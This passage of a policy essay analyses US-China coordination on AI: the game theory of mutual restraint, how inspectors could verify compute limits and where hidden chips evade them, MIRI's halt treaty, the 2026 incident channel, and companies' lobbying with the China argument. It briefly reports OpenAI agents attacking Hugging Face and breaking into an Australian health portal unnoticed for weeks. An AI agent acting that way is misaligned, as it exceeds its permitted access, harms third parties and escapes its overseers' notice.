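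In the high-risk case, a country should hold back if it is at least 64% confident that its rival will. If the risks were 50% and 60%, 27% confidence would be enough. So the more both sides fear losing control, the less they need to trust each other to hold back. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, makes a similar point on *World Weekly* (2026), a programme on the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. He says the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the 1950s to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over.

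But both governments have to believe in the danger. If Washington expects the high risk and Beijing the low one, Beijing will race. An official in Beijing might also think that AI brings power only gradually and that an American lead would be tolerable, and so score it 0.8. At the low risk, a race is then worth 0.81 to him, slightly more than mutual restraint, so he has no reason to want an agreement about pace.

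Premise 2 makes cooperation harder in another way. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that players can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to meet again, because each can punish cheating in the next round. A country that expects cheating to give it a decisive advantage doesn't expect to be punished later. Developers strengthen the case for an agreement when they warn about loss of control, but they also give each side a reason to break it by saying that the winner takes everything.

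### Lead first or talks first

Anthropic wants the United States to negotiate from a large lead because it expects the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing. Bessent thinks China discusses safety only because America is ahead. Critics such as Katzke and Futerman would negotiate first, because a country openly seeking dominance can hardly persuade its rival that it will show restraint.

Nuclear history supports both views. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to put all nuclear work under an international authority and to give up its own bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. But in 1983 NATO began stationing new missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate about them. Soviet negotiators walked out but later returned, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to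 destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

NATO's missiles gave it leverage because it was willing to give them up. The closest equivalent in AI is America's control of the advanced chips that China wants. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials left chip export controls out of their AI talks in September 2026. Amodei also wants to keep the controls while the two countries cooperate on safety.

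That leaves China with less to gain, though it might still gain something. If a lead in AI compounds, a speed limit on AI development in both countries would stop the American lead from becoming decisive, so China could have a strong interest in one. The United States would have less interest for the same reason, as Trump's reluctance to add guardrails shows. A large American lead may therefore make China willing to negotiate while convincing Washington that it doesn't need a deal.

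Starting with concessions is risky too. If the United States sold China more chips as a gesture of goodwill and the talks failed, it would have given up part of its lead for nothing. It could reduce this risk by easing its chip controls in small steps, each taken only after China had let inspectors into more of its data centres.

### What inspectors could check

Distrust is the main obstacle in a stag hunt, so an agreement needs a way for each side to catch the other cheating. Compute is the easiest thing to check because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, and satellites can identify the largest data centres by their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.

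Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for checking how countries use their chips in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has three parts:

1. Chips regularly save a snapshot of the model they are training.
2. Developers keep records of each training run, detailed enough for inspectors to repeat parts of it and compare the results with the snapshots.
3. Governments track who buys chips, so that nobody can build up a large undeclared stock.

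Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden training run, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. But sampling declared chips cannot reveal a run on undeclared ones, and China already has many chips that Washington never agreed to sell it. Beijing would have to admit to having those chips before inspectors could sample them. By the earlier calculation, about 30,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three months. That is less than 5% of the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Those 30,000 chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is much easier to hide than a gigawatt campus.

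Inspectors must also work quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect within about a month if a country diverts material it could use directly in a bomb, but someone with 300,000 hidden H100 chips could finish the same training run in less than ten days.

| What an agreement could limit | How inspectors could check it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factory records, serial numbers, counts at data centres | Smuggled chips and secret Chinese production |
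| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Small or military sites |
| Large training runs | Snapshots and training records | Dangerous models that need only a small run |
| Compute used for AI research | Checks on what each group of chips is doing | Research can look like serving customers |
| New algorithms | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | An idea leaves almost no physical trace |

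The gaps grow towards the bottom of the table, which is unfortunate because recent progress has come mainly from research and better algorithms. A cap on research compute would therefore cover more than a limit on training runs, but inspectors would struggle to tell research from ordinary business. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model uses much of the compute to attempt tasks, which from outside looks much like answering customers.

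Inspectors who could tell the difference would also learn a lot about how a company builds its models, which neither government would want the other's experts to know. Inspectors could instead use software inside the data centre to report only whether a developer has broken a limit. Each government would then have to trust that the other had not tampered with the software or the chips it runs on.

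An agreement is possible despite these problems. One that detects only large violations could work if small ones bring little advantage, because each country would know that the other could not get far ahead unnoticed. But if a small secret project could produce a decisive lead, the agreement would have to detect even a few hidden chips.

### Treaties for a halt

Some people want an agreement to stop AI development well before it reaches superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The statement is a few dozen words long and has no plan for enforcement.

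In November 2025, MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors runs above 10^22. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could still use existing models.

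The limit on clusters is strict because a cluster small enough to hide in an ordinary office building could reach 10^24 operations within months. At the rate assumed above, 300 H100s would take a little over three months, while sixteen would take about five years.

Better algorithms would weaken the limits. If developers need three to 60 times less compute each year to reach the same ability, a training run that is harmless when the treaty begins may be dangerous two years later. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This is the most troubling part of the proposal, because governments would have to watch what researchers study and publish, which would make a democracy a little more like the states it fears. Supporters can answer that countries already restrict research on nuclear weapons, though far fewer people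 do that research and very little of it takes place on ordinary computers.

MIRI concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Its draft makes sense to someone who thinks the risk is at least as high as the right-hand column of the first table shows, and probably much higher. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would, by accepting the treaty, give up most of the future benefits of AI to avoid a danger that careful developers might handle.

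### A few people and a telephone

In *An easy coordination problem?*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) doubts that an agreement is as hard to reach as everyone assumes. She points out that Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all say AI poses a huge risk while competing to build it. She asks what would stop them if they talked and all decided they wanted to pause. They are rich, clever and well connected, and one of them is a champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. The Chinese leader would have to agree too, and she asks whether they really have no way to contact him or nothing he wants.

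Grace's question has real answers. A pause agreed among American competitors could break antitrust law, investors could replace a chief executive who gave up too much money, and companies outside the agreement could catch up. Grace also says little about verification, which remains difficult even for people who want the same thing. But her question shifts the burden of proof to those who say that coordination is impossible, who should be able to say who refused and what they refused.

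By autumn, Amodei had asked for coordination, but Altman had told his staff that OpenAI could not risk its competitive position while waiting for others. The US president also resisted new limits, though Grace had not listed him among the people whose agreement might be hard to get.

### Chinese answers to Amodei

Chinese state media attacked Amodei's September essay within a day, mainly for the measures it proposes against China. In the Global Times report, Xiang Ligang called them "hostile" and "groundless". Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, objected that the essay puts AI safety, national security and commercial interests into the same framework. He said companies have a short-term incentive to make AI seem more mysterious and dangerous than it is, but that people should take its long-term risks seriously.

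These critics said little against slowing AI itself. They thought AI safety needed cooperation and that Amodei was turning it into a contest. Their scepticism about his motives could still make an agreement harder, because Beijing will see less need for restraint if it regards the warnings as advertising.

It is less certain that the Chinese government itself responded. Stan, citing the Global Times, attributed the remark about American "technological hegemony" to the commerce ministry. But the Global Times presents the ministry's remarks as a reply to American accusations of distillation, made days before Amodei published his essay, so the ministry may not have been talking about him.

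Other official statements were friendlier to talks with Washington, though not to a coalition of democracies. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States directly, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In November, when reporters asked about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that countries should not divide AI along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, as Yicai's *外交部* (2026) reports. Amodei's entente would divide AI along those lines and form such a circle.

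### The September dialogue

According to *World Weekly*, the United States and China held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a summit in Lima, their leaders affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in principle to resume government talks on AI.

Trump's officials made a more concrete offer in Manhattan on 20 September, when Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. A few days later, the Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

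At the Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

People have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has explained which incidents the channel would cover or what Washington and Beijing would tell each other. As of mid-November, public statements still had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China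 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days before OpenAI realised they were responsible. In June another of its agents got into an Australian government health data portal. *World Weekly* reports that OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, a warning through the new channel would have come nearly three months after the intrusion, unless China had found the intrusion itself. The channel will be much more useful if companies have to watch their agents closely and report problems to their own governments at once.

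Trump made clear that he did not want the dialogue to lead to rules. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

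A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He also announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the leaders of six large American technology companies had signed to address concerns about AI. The accord gives Beijing little assurance because a company can stop complying whenever it likes. An agreement with China would require the US government to answer for what American companies do.

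### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the talks promised for November took place as a separate meeting. They were still due a week after Bessent's speech of 10 November. Since then, neither government appears to have published an account of a formal round or any of the shared testing methods that he expected.

The clearest result of the month came from Trump and Xi's hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account. He gave two versions of the principle in the same sentence, saying that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, since it would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a battle that a general had started. Udinmwen (2026),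 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

It would also be very hard to verify, because nobody outside an army can tell whether an officer considered an order or just clicked to approve it. Even an officer who means to check can be misled. *World Weekly* recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. People were involved throughout, but an officer caught the mistake only just before the operation began, once somebody asked where the intelligence had come from.

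Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones. Xi met Trump anyway, and by Bessent's account they reached an understanding. This suggests chip controls don't rule out modest agreements. On the day they met, however, Trump opposed global rules he thought could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

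### Will China cooperate?

The events of 2026 contradict the simplest version of the claim that China will not cooperate. China has talked to the United States about AI, agreed to a channel for incidents and, if Bessent's account is right, accepted a principle about military AI. Its leader publicly asked for more coordination on safety than the American president wanted.

Xi gave up little by making his request. Any follower benefits if the leader slows down, and China has not offered to let inspectors count its chips or to cap its own research. It has also broken off contact with Washington when relations were bad. In February 2023 it refused a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. If Beijing closed an incident channel during a crisis, both countries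 would lose it when they needed it most.

There is some evidence that China might agree to limits on AI. It has accepted international inspections of its chemical industry since 1997, under a treaty that holds every member to the same rules. In March 2024, leading Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Hinton and other Western researchers in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One was that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Scientists do not decide Chinese policy, but China has experts who understand why a limit on recursive self-improvement might be in its interest.

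The argument that democracies must build advanced AI before China depends on the claim that China would reject or secretly break a verified limit on the pace of AI development, even if the United States accepted the same limit. Nobody has tested this claim, because the United States has not offered such a limit. China would also have reasons to doubt an American offer. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, though it left the treaty after accusing Russia of violating it.

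Washington could test the claim by proposing a small verified measure that would not reduce the US lead. For example, each country could let the other's inspectors count the chips in one large data centre. If China refused, supporters of the China argument would have better evidence for it. If China accepted, both governments would learn about inspections before they had to rely on them.

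## Commercial interest and lobbying

Chinese critics of Amodei's September essay suspected a commercial motive. American critics make the same charge against the whole industry, and they can cite nearly ten years of lobbying. Companies that sell AI, chips and military software have used the rivalry with China to ask Washington for contracts, subsidies, exemptions from laws and limits on their competitors. Some of these requests follow from the China argument, but others would benefit the companies just as much if China had no AI industry.

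### Who used the argument, and for what

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins its history in 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones.

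Military suppliers made the same argument while they were winning large contracts. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This timing does not prove that the warnings led to the contracts or the larger funding requests. Wang testified after Scale AI had won its deal, the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, and China's army was modernising.

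Under Joe Biden, officials who worried about AGI concentrated on denying chips to China. Transformer names Tarun Chhabra among the people behind the export controls of October 2022. He now runs national security policy at Anthropic and asks Congress to tighten the controls. He supported them years before Anthropic employed him, so his salary there can't explain his view, but Anthropic may have hired him because of it.

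Donald Trump's officials continued to talk about a race with China but changed the policy. Several of them thought AGI was not close, and they defined winning as getting the world to use American technology, which for some included selling chips to China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer. Two administrations have used the race argument to support opposite chip policies, so it is little help in deciding which policy is right.

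The companies have also used the argument against safety rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his stated reason was that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. In 2025 the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections). It raised more than $100 million and opposes policies it thinks would help China gain superiority in AI.

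### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

OpenAI's submission to the White House, signed by the company's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025), is the best single example because it applies the argument to so many things. The administration had asked for suggestions for an AI Action Plan it was preparing, and OpenAI made five sets of proposals and tied each of them to China. A simple test of each connection is whether OpenAI would have wanted the same thing without a Chinese competitor.

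| Request | Connection OpenAI makes to China | Would OpenAI want it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws, with voluntary federal cooperation instead | State laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones | Yes |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will train on everything | Yes |
| Power lines, faster permits, public finance for data centres | China can marshal energy and money quickly | Yes, but the rivalry adds real urgency |
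| Faster government purchases of AI | China has ambitious targets for using AI in government | Yes |
| Chip controls on China, easier exports to most other countries | China must not get the chips or the customers | Only the easier exports |

OpenAI listed state laws first and counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year, though most state bills never become law. A company that operates nationally has good reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty, but a strict federal law would also give it that. The rivalry with China is relevant only to how strict the rules should be, and Scott Alexander estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would affect the race by 1–2%. OpenAI gave no estimate. It asked specifically for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, and gave SB 1047 as its example. It was therefore using the danger from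 China to avoid compulsory checks on whether developers can control their models, an ability that is assumed in premise 4.

OpenAI made its boldest claim about copyright, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies lost the right to do so. Meyer (2025) covered the request under the headline *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. Losing that right would hurt American companies, since they could not negotiate with the owners of every page on the internet. But they could still buy licences for much of the best material, and for that material the dispute is about who gets the money. OpenAI has also objected when others learned from its own work. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had got around its restrictions to collect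 its models' answers. Breaking a contract is legally different from training on a published book, though novelists may see little difference between the two.

The case for infrastructure is better. Data centres need electricity, and according to Anthropic's testimony in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. OpenAI said that new power lines could take ten years or more. If compute decides who leads, that delay matters. It is less obvious why taxpayers should help pay for the infrastructure. OpenAI wanted tax credits, loans and government guarantees, but it also wrote that investors had hundreds of billions of dollars ready to put into AI infrastructure.

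Government purchasing has the weakest connection to competition with China. Software companies needed 12 to 18 months to get through the federal security process, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. That delay would be worth fixing even if China were not a competitor. One of the qualifications OpenAI suggested for a faster route was that a company have its own model in the top 20 on a recognised test. OpenAI met this requirement, but most of the government's usual software suppliers did not.

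Only the controls on China depend entirely on the rivalry. OpenAI combined them with a plan to "apply a commercial growth lens" to the rest of the world, remove limits on how much compute most countries could buy, and persuade allies to ban Huawei's chips. Countries would qualify for the best terms by using AI in ways that promoted their citizens' freedom. Two months later, OpenAI chose the UAE as its first foreign partner.

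OpenAI got part of what it wanted. According to Transformer, the Action Plan of July 2025 called for issuing permits faster, using AI more in government and discouraging state regulation. But Congress still has not overridden the state laws. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were writing narrower laws, including some on what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House draft in June 2026 would override state laws for three years. By November, technology companies had lost the fight in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

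### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2025) had submitted its own requests a week before OpenAI. It wanted the government to test powerful models for national security risks, and to require companies to run such tests if evidence of critical risks emerged. It also wanted help protecting AI laboratories from spies. It asked for export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, anti-smuggling agreements with any high-risk country that wanted a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips, and a lower limit on the size of chip orders allowed without a licence. The limit at the time was 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million.

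These requests follow from the China argument more directly than a copyright exception does. They also cost Anthropic almost nothing, because it buys chips and doesn't sell them, and they would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer. The same is true of its campaign against distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Stopping distillation would protect the American lead, and it would protect Anthropic from cheaper products that imitate its own.

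Parts of Anthropic's submission look like a sales plan. Anthropic wanted the government to identify every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to each one, which would cover nearly every office job in the civil service. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. When the Action Plan came out, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations matched its submission, but again asked for strict export controls.

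Even people with the opposite interest support Anthropic's main factual claim, that American chip controls hold Chinese laboratories back. DeepSeek's founder, who had nothing to gain from the controls, said that chips were his problem. A policymaker can therefore believe the claim without trusting Anthropic at all.

### Nvidia's opposite conclusion

Nvidia says that America will win by selling chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, and that the United States must not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He argues that the United States keeps its influence over Chinese developers if they depend on American chips. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial research firm Gavekal,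 compared this approach to a drug dealer's. Huang has estimated China's AI market at $50 billion.

Amodei replies that China will build its own chips whatever Washington does, so selling it chips only helps it in the meantime. Nvidia reported in August that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of its H200 chip even where Washington had approved them. This supports Amodei, because it shows that Beijing is trying not to depend on American chips. But the restrictions also mean that approved sales help Chinese laboratories less than the American approvals suggest.

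Huang's own statements are hard to reconcile. He said in May that Chinese chipmakers were "flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). If China already has enough chips, American sales would add little to its military power, which supports his case for selling. But they would also do little to make China dependent, and creating that dependence is his main reason for selling.

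At a Senate hearing on 3 December, both parties turned the China argument against Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, says that losing the race is not an option and that profit must never come before patriotism. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accuses Huang of increasing Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk. She also wants to rein in AI development in the United States. Her position shows that someone can support strict chip controls without accepting that American companies must build as fast as they can.

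### Should company leaders set the pace?

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't want AI companies to police themselves. He writes that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, for example by making competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. He expects Amodei to revise any proposal that gets in the company's way.

Karpf's best example is the plan to give outside evaluators desks inside AI companies. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, they would soon apply for jobs at the company. If the industry's own funders matched the engineers' salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur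 Andersen, which approved the accounts of its client Enron until Enron collapsed.

This objection holds for voluntary evaluators. It is weaker against Amodei's November proposal that Congress require evaluators and give the government power to block models. A company that only wanted to regulate itself would not ask for that. Karpf could reply that large companies often welcome rules they can afford but smaller competitors can't.

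The conflict of interest is more serious when companies judge the lead over China. Under Amodei's rule, democracies may slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and the companies know most about the size of that lead. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". In October 2026, Altman said that OpenAI was far ahead while arguing against relying on chip controls. Both statements may have been true at the time, but each suited what the company wanted then, and nobody outside it could check the second. If the size of the lead is to determine how much safety work companies do, somebody else has to measure it.

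### Motive and truth

The companies' defenders can reply that a self-interested claim may still be true. Drug companies profit when their drugs work, and many of their drugs do work, so regulators require trials rather than simply disbelieving the companies. The premises of the China argument likewise need to be tested rather than dismissed because AI companies benefit from them.

Critics of the argument also have interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND and another research centre whose work shaped Biden's chip policy. The same foundation paid for some of the argument's early support and for one of its most thorough critiques, so dismissing research because of its funding would mean dismissing both.

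A commercial motive can reduce how much can be learned from a company's own statements. Suppose a company would warn that China was close behind 95% of the time when this was true and 90% of the time when it was false, because the warning helps the company either way. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that China was close behind should raise that to only about 51% after hearing the warning. The warning may be correct, but it provides almost no evidence.

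Costly actions are better evidence of a company's sincerity. Suppose a company that believes its own argument would give up significant revenue for it 30% of the time, and a company that doesn't would do so 10% of the time. An observer who thought a company had a 50% chance of being sincere should raise that to 75% after seeing it give up the revenue, though the company could still be wrong.

### What Anthropic's ban cost

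Anthropic's supporters usually cite its September 2025 decision to stop serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. An executive told the Financial Times that the decision would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reported that Anthropic also expected to lose some of that business to competitors.

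Anthropic's revenue was then running at more than $5 billion a year. If the loss was $100 million to $300 million a year, the ban cost up to 6% of revenue. That is more than a symbolic amount, but a company growing as fast as Anthropic could make it up within weeks. Investors had just valued the company at $183 billion. Anthropic already refused customers inside China, so the new rule mainly affected Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

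The real loss may have been smaller. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* describes a Financial Times report that Ant Financial and ByteDance still reached Claude through cloud services, Singapore subsidiaries or software that hides a user's location. The ban also had commercial benefits. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese-owned customers could use Claude to distil its models and to compete with American companies. It then asked Congress to consider similar limits for the whole industry, which would have stopped its American competitors from picking up the customers it had refused. Anthropic may have asked out of sincere concern, since a ban by one supplier achieves little, or only to avoid losing sales to OpenAI.

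The ban cost Anthropic money, so it is moderate evidence that Anthropic believes what it says. To follow the same principle, Nvidia would have to give up a market more than a hundred times as large as Anthropic's loss.

The argument has also unintentionally cost the industry money. When companies tell a government that their product could decide the balance of power, the government is likely to treat it that way. In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days on national security grounds. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that customers would now worry about losing access to any American model, which was "a big advantage to open models".

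### A test for companies

A policymaker can look for cases where the China argument would cost a company something, and see whether the company still applies it.

| Case | What the argument would require | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and chip controls | Support them | Supported them, at almost no cost to itself |
| Anthropic and Chinese-owned customers | Refuse them | Refused them, at a cost of a few per cent of revenue |
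| Anthropic and Gulf investors | Keep autocracies from gaining influence over frontier AI | Took the money |
| OpenAI and foreign data centres | Prefer partners that use AI to make their citizens freer | Chose the UAE first |
| Nvidia and the H200 | Give up sales that strengthen Chinese laboratories | Lobbied to sell, then stopped shipping during the scandal over its chief executive |

The first case is no evidence of sincerity, because a cynical company would have done the same. Anthropic passes the second and does badly on the third. Its March 2025 submission warned that authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies with cheap energy. That warning was about where companies put their data centres, but four months later Amodei decided to accept such governments' money. Huang would reject the standard applied to Nvidia, since he thinks the sales make America stronger. His version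 of the argument hardly ever requires Nvidia to turn down a customer, so the company's support for it is weak evidence of sincerity.

According to the China argument, American companies should keep building advanced AI because China would otherwise lead. That reason would mostly disappear if China accepted a verified limit on the pace of AI development. A company that had made the argument sincerely would then support the limit, even if it delayed the company's next model by a year.
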